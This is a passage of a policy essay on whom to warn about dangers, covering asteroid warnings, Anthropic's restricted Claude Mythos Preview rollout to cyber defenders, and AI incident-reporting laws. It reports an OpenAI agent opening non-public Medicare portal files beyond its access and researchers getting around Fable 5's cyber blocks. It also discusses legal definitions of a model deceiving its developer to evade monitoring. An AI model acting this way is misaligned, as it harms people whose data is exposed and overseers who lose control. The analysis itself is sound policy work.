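| Diameter | Chance this century | Damage | Who could act, given notice |
|---|---|---|---|
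| Over 30 metres | 40% | Fells trees and wooden buildings within 10 kilometres | Residents, by leaving |
| Over 300 metres | 0.2% | Devastates an area the size of a small country, or causes an unprecedented tsunami | Space agencies, by deflecting it; governments and residents, by evacuation |
| Over 1 kilometre | 0.02% | Destroys a region and may disrupt the world's climate | Space agencies, with long notice; governments, by storing food |
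| Over 10 kilometres | Less than one in a million | Mass extinction | Almost nobody, without very long notice |

For the smallest dangerous asteroids, the capacity and exposure criteria give nearly the same list of people to warn, because those under the explosion can save themselves by leaving. They need to know where and when it will happen, but astronomers may find such a small object too late to tell them.

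For larger asteroids, more of the ability to act lies with space agencies, and the chance of preventing an impact depends on the asteroid's size and the warning time. Experts surveyed for Apollo Surveys' *Asteroids and Comets* (2022) gave a 41% chance of stopping an asteroid the size of a cruise ship with five years' warning, but only 17% for one more than half a mile wide. With less than a year's warning, there is little anyone could do to prevent the impact, according to UVA Darden's *Evaluating investments in asteroid detection*, and even evacuation needs substantial notice.

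People who can't help deflect an asteroid would also have a reason to be told about it, because the attempt could shift the danger onto them. At the 2004 conference Rusty Schweickart, a former astronaut who campaigned for asteroid defence, explained that a slow push moves the expected point of impact across the Earth's surface before it moves off the planet. If the push stopped halfway, the asteroid could hit a country that had been safe. That country's government could object only if it knew about the plan. If only space agencies were briefed, the countries that own the rockets would choose the direction of the push.

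An unstoppable extinction is the least likely of these cases, and for asteroids it is also the one astronomers are least likely to discover late. Big asteroids are bright and pass the Earth many times before they hit, so Morrison and colleagues expected either decades of warning or none at all. Decades would probably be enough to try something. The main exception is a large comet from the outer solar system, which astronomers might not see until it was too late to stop. Sommer's reasoning may be sound for such a comet if only harm counts and someone can be certain of its path, but it is a poor basis for a general warning policy.

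Sommer worried about people who might gain from raising an alarm, but astronomers do not create the asteroids they warn about. Because AI developers do create the systems they warn about, the public may have a claim to hear from them that it could never have against an astronomer.

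## Claude Mythos Preview: telling infrastructure operators and banks first

A flaw in banking software, unlike an asteroid, can become more dangerous once people know about it. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it said could find and exploit such flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic told the public that the model existed and why it was dangerous, but gave the model itself to about fifty organisations so that they could repair their software before criminals had anything similar.

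### Who learned what, and when

The public first heard about the model in March, when Anthropic accidentally left a draft blog post where outsiders could read it. Fortune reported the draft's warning that a wave of such models would outpace the people who defend software. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, reports that shares in seven security companies then fell 5% to 11%.

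Some officials heard more in private. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic said it had briefed senior members of the US government before the launch. The column's writer discloses that his fiancé works at the company. The briefings reached the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American infrastructure, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests new models. Nolan cites an Axios report that Anthropic had told top officials the model made large cyberattacks significantly more likely that year. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, and it was unclear whether the government had accepted the company's offer to help evaluate the model.

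The official announcement came on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named twelve launch partners: Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Many of these partners had already been using the model for several weeks. More than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic also published a system card describing the model's abilities and safety properties, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

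Everyone else learned that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described a few that the software's makers had already repaired. For many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from a text describing the flaw. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw to attackers, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company didn't invent the flaw later.

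On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs to a closed meeting in Washington. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), which revealed the meeting three days later, cited unnamed sources who said the two officials wanted to make sure that the banks knew about the risks and were taking precautions. Jamie Dimon couldn't attend, although his bank, JPMorgan, was the only one of the six that Anthropic had named as a launch partner. The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting that week, and the Bank of England planned one.

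On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the new group filled gaps in power, water, healthcare and communications.

| Who | When | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| US officials | Before 7 April | A private briefing on what the model could do |
| Launch partners | For many, some weeks before 7 April | The model, which could show them flaws in their own software |
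| Volunteers and others who maintain open-source software | As Anthropic reported each flaw | Details of flaws in their own projects |
| Heads of five large banks | 7 April | A private warning from the Treasury and the Federal Reserve |
| The public | March, through the leak; 7 April, officially | Notice of the danger, overall figures and details of some repaired flaws |
| About 150 more organisations | After 2 June | The model, once they met Anthropic's security requirements |

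Anyone reading the news that day could learn that the danger existed, though only selected defenders got details and access, and the bankers may also have learned how worried the government was. Public notice avoided the worst feature of the Helsinki warning before Lockerbie, which thousands of officials saw while most passengers heard nothing.

### Why defenders got a head start

Anthropic's reason for holding back the model is that it creates an information hazard. A description of an unrepaired flaw helps both the programmer who must fix it and the criminal who wants to exploit it. A model that can find thousands of flaws is more dangerous, because whoever has it can produce new descriptions on demand. Defenders therefore need to finish repairs before attackers get the same help.

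The value of a head start depends on how soon attackers would catch up. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that in "something like six months" freely downloadable models would match the best ones at finding bugs. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this kind within 6 to 12 months.

Suppose a company needs seven months with the model to find and repair the serious flaws in its systems, and attackers will get an equally good model in six months whatever Anthropic does. If Anthropic releases its model to everyone today, attackers can start at once, and the company is exposed for seven months. If Anthropic gives nobody the model, the company can't start until the attackers do, and is again exposed for seven months. If Anthropic gives the model to the company alone, the company is exposed for one month.

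This is a strong argument for targeted access. It also shows that an organisation left off the list is as badly off as if Anthropic had told nobody, unless somebody else repairs the software it uses.

A longer list also increases the risk of a leak, because any recipient might lose control of the model. If each recipient has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 5% with 50 recipients, 18% with 200 and nearly 100% with 10,000. These figures are invented, and good security would lower them, but a single leak could end everybody's head start.

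None of this is a reason to hide the danger itself. The announcement was unlikely to give attackers a new idea, because the March leak had already revealed Mythos Preview's abilities, which came from general improvements that rival companies were also pursuing. Public notice probably did some good too, since Anthropic says it prompted many other organisations to check their own code with weaker models that anyone could buy.

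Another reason to be careful with Anthropic's account is that critics have long suspected AI companies of advertising their products by calling them dangerous. Sommer's rule that people who warn of a hazard shouldn't profit from the warning would disqualify Anthropic altogether, which can't be right when nobody else has the model to test. But Anthropic's commercial interest does make outside evidence more valuable.

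### What the defenders found and fixed

Anthropic reported in an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser.

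These figures come from Anthropic or, through Anthropic, from its partners. Outsiders can't check the total of 10,000, because publishing the flaws before they are fixed would put users at risk. The evidence that the model can do what Anthropic claims is somewhat better. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested it on two simulations of long, multi-step cyberattacks, and it was the first model to complete both.

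Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which anyone can read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as serious. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, examined 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were serious. The partners' total of 10,000 may be overstated to a similar degree, depending on who rated those flaws. The firms were working for Anthropic, so their review was not fully independent, though they did reject more than a third of the model's ratings.

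Finding a flaw helps no one until someone repairs it. Anthropic publishes a count of its reports to open-source projects. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May totals to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November totals come from Anthropic (2026). Both sets cover flaws of every severity.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
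| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the backlog of unpatched ones tripled. That backlog will include some false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without outside review. Maintainers may also have fixed flaws without announcing it, and they had hardly had time to deal with October's reports. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, only 39% of those flaws would have been patched more than five months later.

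Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, checked Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws nearly three weeks after it opened. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, he found only 27 repaired flaws listed, although Anthropic had announced 88 advisories. Ten other flaws were past the 90-day deadline after which Anthropic normally publishes details. VulnCheck has a commercial interest because it sells information about software flaws, but anyone could repeat his count. By November Anthropic was counting 733 advisories and similar records, though one flaw can have two records.

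Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they needed time to design repairs. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Meanwhile, companies that scanned their own code with one of Anthropic's publicly available models had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says the companies were faster largely because they could change their own code at once, while open-source repairs usually have to wait for a volunteer.

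This complicates the capacity criterion. A volunteer open-source maintainer who can repair two flaws a month gains little from hearing about twenty, despite knowing the code better than anyone and having the authority to change it. The extra reports may do harm if the disclosure deadline passes and the details become public before users are protected. Garrity notes that Anthropic's policy allows extensions, which reduces this danger but leaves everyone less certain about when details will appear.

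A developer in this position can increase the capacity of those it warns, as well as measure it. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, but only $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Partners can also use the credits to write fixes, but the balance still looks wrong when the shortage is of people with time to check and install them. Anthropic said in June that it meant to shift its support towards that work.

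### Who counts as a capable defender

In *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* (2026), Amber Scorah and Rebecca Petras, co-founders of the AI accountability alliance Back Channel, objected to Anthropic's choice of whom to bring in. They pointed out that it had turned mainly to powerful companies, many of which stand to profit from AI, and had included no labour union, civil society group or organisation that works to hold AI companies accountable. They conceded that one could call Mythos a cybersecurity problem that needed a cybersecurity response, but thought this ignored the wider social consequences.

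A union can't repair an operating system, and sending it details of unrepaired flaws would add risk for almost no benefit. But some of Anthropic's decisions, such as whose systems to protect first and how long to hold the model back, needed more than technical skill. Hospital workers would know a good deal about which computer failures hurt patients most, and could explain this without seeing the flaws. Scorah and Petras are persuasive about those decisions. Their advice would have been hard to act on, though, since they describe their own field as fragmented and underfunded, and it isn't obvious which of its hundreds of groups Anthropic should have called.

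Writers on finance for poorer people raised a different objection, which is harder for defenders of the capacity criterion to dismiss. After the Washington meeting, Tim Ogden of the Financial Access Initiative asked when community banks and credit unions would be invited, and whether regulators in poorer countries were holding such meetings at all. The Initiative's *Financial inclusion’s efficiency is now exposure* summarises a discussion in which Beni Chugh of Dvara Research warned that "no firm is too small" to attack.

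Her reasoning is economic. If a break-in takes $50,000 of expert labour and succeeds one time in five, a criminal needs to expect more than $250,000 from each success. If an AI model cuts the cost to $500, the threshold falls to $2,500, and a village lender becomes worth robbing. Small institutions had been protected because attacking them cost more than it was likely to earn, and cheaper attacks remove that protection.

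These lenders run computer systems and can install updates, change passwords or disconnect a vulnerable machine. Like the gate operator whose own house stands below the dam, they are both exposed to the danger and able to act on it. Leaving them out may therefore violate the capacity criterion as well as the exposure criterion. The same is true of a rural hospital or a town's water company.

Their capacity varies. Andrée Simon of Finca International said that microfinance institutions, which make small loans to poor customers, were "not even close" to affording basic modern technology. FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos* cites the International Monetary Fund's finding that financial cybersecurity rules in developing economies are often inadequate. Giving a microfinance lender an expensive model might achieve little unless someone also paid for staff to use it.

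FinDev Gateway also describes a July 2024 attack on a technology company that served small banks across rural India. The attack disrupted payments at nearly 300 institutions, and customers couldn't withdraw cash. The case shows how exposed small banks are, but it also suggests that the best party to warn may be a supplier they share, since one warning to that company might have protected all of them.

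Anthropic's best reply relies on the same point. Its first partners maintain software that many others use, so a repair at Microsoft or the Linux Foundation protects people nobody briefed. Anthropic says that fixing partners' code reduces risk for "billions of end users". Software makers also come close to meeting the conditions for relying on an intermediary, since they know their own code, can change it and lose customers if they don't. But the reply fails for a bank that runs programs it wrote thirty years ago. It also fails for any organisation that doesn't install the update, and Anthropic accepts that releasing a patch doesn't guarantee that it will be widely installed.

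Limited time for vetting is another reason to start with a short list. Anthropic had to be confident that each recipient would keep the model safe, and checking fifty organisations is much easier than checking fifty thousand. This argument was reasonable in April, but it weakens as the months pass because the organisations still waiting lose more of the head start.

Anthropic chose the June group by the size of the possible disaster. For most of the group, it estimated that a major attack on the organisation could affect more than 100 million people. This test is sensible if each organisation is considered alone, but it would exclude small ones however many there are. Five thousand credit unions with 20,000 members each also serve 100 million people, and cheap automated attacks could hit thousands of them at once. A fairer test would consider similar organisations together and look for a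 supplier or trade body that could help them all.

Anthropic described the expansion as one stage among several. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would likely need access to the most advanced tools, so its roughly 200 partners were at most about one in a thousand of those who would need it. In the meantime it sold a tool that scans code with its public models, a useful but weaker alternative for smaller organisations with some money and staff.

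### A bank briefing without a record

Neither the Treasury nor the Federal Reserve published an account of what Bessent and Powell told the banks. Other accounts differ on who was invited. The Financial Access Initiative says the officials called the heads of the twenty largest American banks, while Bloomberg names six, including Dimon.

Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, argues that this informality is a problem for the banks themselves. If one of them suffers a serious attack, shareholders may claim that its directors ignored a warning from the two most senior financial officials in the country. Without a record, neither side could easily prove what the warning was or what a careful board would have done about it. In the Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, he proposes joint guidance from the financial regulators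 and CISA with these requirements:

- The agencies would state in advance what kind of evidence justifies calling a meeting, such as a credible finding that a model is much better than earlier tools at discovering flaws.
- They would define who must attend. At a minimum this would include the most important banks and major energy and healthcare organisations.
- They would send a written summary to everyone who attended, within a fixed period.
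- Each organisation would pass the summary to the board committee responsible for risk, and document its response.

Shah expects the objection that officials speak more freely when nobody takes notes, because lawyers can later demand the notes. He answers that the banks' lawyers are already writing their own versions of the meeting, which the agencies can't correct.

His last requirement would make warnings harder for banks to ignore than the FAA's bulletins were for airlines before Lockerbie. The summary would remain confidential, though, so the banks' customers would benefit only indirectly. Shah's list of categories would add energy and healthcare, but its minimum version would still omit the small lenders Ogden worried about.

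Officials could publish more than Shah asks for without helping an attacker. The date of the meeting, the names of the institutions and the general subject reveal no flaw. If the Treasury had released those facts on 7 April, the community banks could have asked for their own meeting that week.

### After the June restrictions

On 2 June, the day Anthropic announced its expansion, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer would give the government a powerful new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and the developer and the government would choose those partners together. It also told Homeland Security to make cybersecurity tools easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, including the most capable models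 "where appropriate". This partly addresses the complaint about small organisations, but the order sets no target for how many should receive help.

A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the public version, Claude Fable 5, had blocks on cybersecurity tasks. The other version, Claude Mythos 5, had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

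On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing either model. Officials had heard that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's blocks. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. The lack of detail made it harder for Anthropic to fix whatever was wrong.

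Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that officials in Europe and other allied countries were frustrated that their access now depended on Washington. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that Fable 5 would return to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still working with the government to give its wider group of American and foreign partners access to Mythos 5.

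During those weeks the list depended partly on nationality, which doesn't show who is exposed or who can act. Officials considered nationality because they worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A leak there could have ended the defenders' head start. But nationality only roughly predicts who will leak a model. A foreign company may also maintain software that American hospitals use, so excluding its engineers can leave Americans less safe. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls export controls a "blunt tool" for this purpose, because the models stay on American computers and people abroad reach them over the internet.

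On 26 June OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, similarly released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved. In April Anthropic had mostly decided for itself who was a trustworthy defender, but by the end of June the government had a large say in that choice at both companies. An elected government has a better claim to make the choice than a private company, but it may also have its own reasons for favouring some defenders over others. Neither company published criteria for its list that a rejected applicant could use to appeal.

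In October Anthropic began relying more on applications to decide who gets access. On its Project Glasswing page, it announced three levels of access for security professionals who qualify, with existing partners moving to one called Specialized Access. This comes closer to meeting the capacity criterion than April's list did, because a capable organisation that Anthropic has never heard of can now apply, though a small lender with no security staff probably still can't.

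### When the repairs themselves cause trouble

In mid-November 2026, a series of computer failures hit the United States within a few days. Microsoft's email stopped working, airlines halted flights, JPMorgan Chase customers lost banking services, and Apple and Marriott had major outages. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the failures came from many organisations patching and upgrading old systems, not from a cyberattack. Senator Mark Warner blamed AI for some of the pressure to patch, because it finds flaws in so many systems that companies and agencies feel they must fix them all at once. The Los Angeles Times reported both explanations in *‘It’s not fine’* (2026).

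Microsoft, JPMorgan and Apple were all launch partners in Project Glasswing, but nobody has shown that a repair prompted by Mythos caused any of these failures. Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford, said nobody yet knew whether the failures had a common cause.

If Clayton is right, people who were never briefed bore some of the burden of the repairs meant to protect them. They could have used a warning too. A bank can tell its customers that it is making urgent repairs and that payments may fail this week, without revealing which system is weak. It would have to word the notice carefully, since a rush to withdraw money would cause other problems, but customers could then pay a bill early or keep a little cash at home.

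## AI reporting rules: what goes to officials and what goes to the public

Anthropic decided largely for itself whom to tell about Claude Mythos Preview. Three American states and the European Union now make some of these decisions for AI developers, with rules on what they must report, to whom and how soon. Most information about specific dangers goes to officials, while the public gets general documents and, in the states, yearly totals.

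### Two proposals from 2024

A proposal from June 2024 was modeled on the private reporting of software flaws. A developer or outside researcher who found that a model had a dangerous capability, such as helping an amateur design a virus, would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass the important reports to "defenders", meaning government agencies, AI companies and other businesses able to respond. The aim was to give defenders as much time as possible before the information became public.

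This arrangement closely follows the capacity criterion, with those who can act warned first and the public last. A coordinator is useful because a company whose model can help design a virus may not know which agency could prepare for one. But if the coordinator misjudges a report, the defenders may never hear about it.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report different information to different recipients. Only government would learn about planned training runs and training methods, which are commercially sensitive. Government, other developers and independent experts would learn about test results, dangerous capabilities, safeguards and incidents, including near misses.

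Any government body receiving reports would need to keep secrets, understand the information, have the resources and legal authority to respond, and act impartially. The last three resemble conditions that emerged from the drug and asbestos cases for relying on an intermediary. The list lacks one condition, a duty to the exposed people, who might have no remedy if the body did nothing.

Other developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own. This gives companies a reason to join, but a careless company that refuses may be the one that most needs to hear about a failed safeguard. Under the capacity criterion, that company should still get the warning. Withholding reports from it seems reasonable for routine lessons but much less so for an urgent danger.

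Kolt and colleagues do not list the public as a recipient of reports. Some of the experts on their list would come from universities and civil society groups and could speak up for exposed people, but they would have to keep what they learned secure.

### The rules in four places

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and, in March 2026, an amended version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm's summary of Illinois's SB 315, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the three state laws as sharing one template.

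All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put their heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by helping someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

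The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to track and report serious incidents. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to meet this and other safety duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but regulators will presume that a developer who follows it complies with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission notes that the safety chapter applies to only a small number of companies.

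| Rule | What developers report | To whom | How fast | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents; summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of models | Office of Emergency Services | Incidents within 15 days of discovery; summaries normally every three months | Safety frameworks, risk summaries for released models, yearly anonymised totals from 2027 |
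| New York, RAISE Act | The same | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that one has occurred; summaries normally every three months | The same, with yearly totals from 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | The state emergency agency; incidents also go to the Attorney General | As in New York | The same, with yearly totals from 2029, plus a summary and redacted copy of an independent audit |
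| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents; a full safety report on each model | The EU's AI Office and other relevant authorities | Incidents within 2 to 15 days, by severity; the model report before the model goes on the market | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, but only where publication is necessary |

The California entries follow AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted law, and the New York entries follow the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois entries follow the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as the state Senate passed it. Illinois Senate Democrats gave the same reporting deadlines after the governor signed the final act. The European deadlines for incidents come from the Future of Life Institute (2025), which also says that developers must send updates every four weeks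 until they resolve an incident.

New York's shorter deadline was a compromise. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the governor had wanted California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened. Legislators won the 72-hour deadline and the lower standard of reasonable belief.

The lower standard may matter more than the deadline. A company might spend a month investigating whether a model evaded its controls, and under the governor's version the 15 days would start only at the end of that month. The Code also covers some suspected incidents, such as when a developer reasonably suspects a model of seriously disrupting critical infrastructure (ALLAI, 2025). Asteroid observers use a much lower threshold and formally notify governments at a 1% chance of impact.

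### What counts as an incident

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

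Only the last can occur before anyone suffers harm. On a literal reading, a developer whose model weights were stolen would not have to report an incident until someone got hurt. A company's discovery that its new model can help design a virus is not an incident either. The 2024 proposals called for developers to report that kind of discovery. Under the state laws, it would appear in the public summary when a large developer released the model, or earlier in a confidential summary if the company was already using the model internally.

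The laws also barely specify who should act on a report. California's Office of Emergency Services must review each developer's report. The office or the Attorney General may then pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Hospitals and water companies are not on that list, though they might be the ones able to limit the damage. The coordinator in the 2024 proposal was meant to pass reports to such defenders. The state rules follow the capacity criterion in preferring officials to the public, but they don't ensure that reports reach those who can act directly.

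### When lives are at immediate risk

One provision does match the recipient of the warning to the danger. In all three states, a developer that learns a critical safety incident could soon kill or badly injure someone must, within 24 hours, tell any police or public safety agency that has jurisdiction and is appropriate to the incident. If a model took over the pumps at a chemical works and injured a worker, the developer could call the local fire service at once and report to the Office of Emergency Services later.

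This is almost purely the capacity criterion. People who live beside the chemical works have no right to a call, whereas American intelligence agencies must warn the intended victim of a murder plot or someone responsible for protecting that victim. The difference is defensible, because an AI developer has no list of the neighbours and firefighters can knock on their doors. But the provision doesn't require the developer to find out whether anyone has warned them.

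The law also has a gap, because it covers only danger that arises from a critical safety incident. Suppose thieves steal a model and the developer learns that they will use it to attack a hospital tomorrow. The theft may not count as such an incident, because nobody has been injured yet. A decent developer would call the police anyway, but a law about imminent danger should require it.

### What everybody can read

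Large developers in the three states must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, although Illinois does not require this until 2028. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Anyone may read these documents, including people who can do nothing about the risks, so this part of the laws follows the exposure criterion. California's legislators said they wanted to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks".

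The public mostly gets general information. Developers may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security from the documents they publish, though they must describe what they removed and why as far as those concerns allow. All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws, so someone who reads everything on a company's website may not learn of a recent incident, such as a model deceiving the company's staff.

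Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This rules out false reassurance, but a company that has had an incident can usually comply by saying nothing.

From 2028, Illinois also requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. The auditor can see the unredacted documents, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it, which gives residents an account from someone who has seen the evidence they can't.

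The European Code, by contrast, requires a developer to publish summaries of its framework and model reports only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, the Code's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. This condition again applies the capacity criterion, this time to the public as a whole. It does not require publication simply because people are exposed to a danger.

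A broad reading of the condition would often require publication, because outside researchers can find mistakes in a company's risk assessment, just as amateur astronomers helped resolve the asteroid scare of January 2004. But the developer first judges what is necessary, and it has obvious reasons to read the condition narrowly. California's rule is better in this respect because it doesn't require the company to predict what readers will do with the information.

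### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, opened non-public files on an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

At least a month passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. Better monitoring might have shortened that time, but a reporting deadline would not have, because it starts only when a developer discovers or suspects an incident. OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than even the 10-day minimum, and California's 15-day deadline may also have been shorter than the actual delay.

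Neither deadline would have applied even if the state laws had covered Australia. Opening some files falls far short of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion of damage, and nothing suggests that it hurt anyone physically. The incident would have counted only if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around the company's controls and thereby shown a materially greater catastrophic risk. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report it to officials in the United States. The Code may define serious incidents more broadly, but its reports go to European authorities.

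Earlier notice would have been most useful to whoever runs the portal. They could have closed the gap that let the agent in, checked whether anyone else had used it, and saved the access records before the system deleted them. Operators of similar portals could have checked their own systems, and other AI developers could have looked for the same behaviour in their agents. All of them could have acted directly on a warning, so the delay looks bad by the capacity criterion alone.

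Who was exposed depends on what the files contained. If they were patients' records, the patients were exposed, and they could also have done something about it themselves, such as watching for fraud or asking for a new card number. If the files were staff manuals, the agent exposed hardly anybody, though its behaviour might still have been a sign of trouble elsewhere.

If the gap in the portal was still open in August, telling all Australians then would have been a mistake, because the warning could have helped someone exploit it. The portal's operator should have heard first, within a day or two, and any affected patients as soon as the operator had closed the gap. The Australian government was a good intermediary for the patients because it could act on the portal and answers to the people who use it. But it couldn't protect anyone before 10 September because nobody had told it about the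 gap.

### Whether the officials did anything

Under reporting rules, officials receive warnings on behalf of everyone exposed to the risk. Officials are more likely to act on a warning if someone can find out when they don't. The people exposed have the most reason to check, but they can't ask what happened to a warning they don't know about. So even when they can't reduce the danger themselves, they need enough information to judge how officials responded.

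This requires surprisingly little information:

- that a developer gave a warning, and on what date;
- which office received it;
- what kind of danger it concerned;
- what the office did, and by when.

An attacker couldn't learn how to break into anything from this information. In the Medicare case, three dates alone show that OpenAI waited at least ten days after learning of the problem. Australians can ask why, and they can ask their government what it did after 10 September.

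The yearly reports in the three states would not give readers enough information to ask such questions. The laws require the offices to anonymise and combine information about incidents, without naming developers, but don't require them to state how they responded. If an office receives twelve reports in a year and acts on three, a reader who learns only the total can't tell whether the other nine were trivial or whether officials neglected them. The Illinois audit doesn't provide this information because it examines the company, not the officials.

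California's totals may also omit incidents that developers report only to the federal government. The Office of Emergency Services can let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's, and that rule need not require a report to the state. New York avoids this gap by requiring developers to send it a copy of any such federal report at the same time.

Publicity matters more when the people exposed to a risk have no other remedy. New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but the Act gives injured people no right to sue under it. The smallest companies subject to the penalty have $500 million in annual revenue, of which $1 million is 0.2%. Their executives may worry more about pressure from customers and voters than about the fine.

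This kind of accountability isn't available to everyone. A Californian can complain to a state legislator about an emergency office that fails to act, but an Australian exposed to the same model has no vote in California. Publishing the basic facts at least lets foreign governments and journalists ask questions on behalf of people outside the state.

### Candour and tiers

The main objection to publicity is that it will make companies less candid. A developer that expects its report to appear in the newspapers may decide that an unclear event wasn't an incident, or avoid investigating it closely. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at a workshop of 22 experts suggested that without legal protection, companies and others may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks. The participants mentioned a precedent in American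 aviation, where NASA runs a confidential safety reporting system because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators.

Publicity could backfire if it makes companies report fewer incidents. As a hypothetical example, suppose companies report 90% of incidents when reports are secret, and officials act properly on half of those reports, so 45% of incidents get a proper response. If full publicity makes officials act properly on 70% of reports but companies report only 60% of incidents, the share falls to 42%. In this example, publicity does better only if companies still report more than about 64% of incidents.

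The workshop's suggestions are expert opinion, not measurements of how companies behave, and nobody knows the real figures. The objection is weaker against the state laws than against a voluntary scheme, because a developer that hides an incident breaks the law. But officials can punish only the violations they discover, and a near miss inside a laboratory is easy to hide. So confidentiality matters more for near misses than for incidents that have already hurt people, which outsiders may notice anyway.

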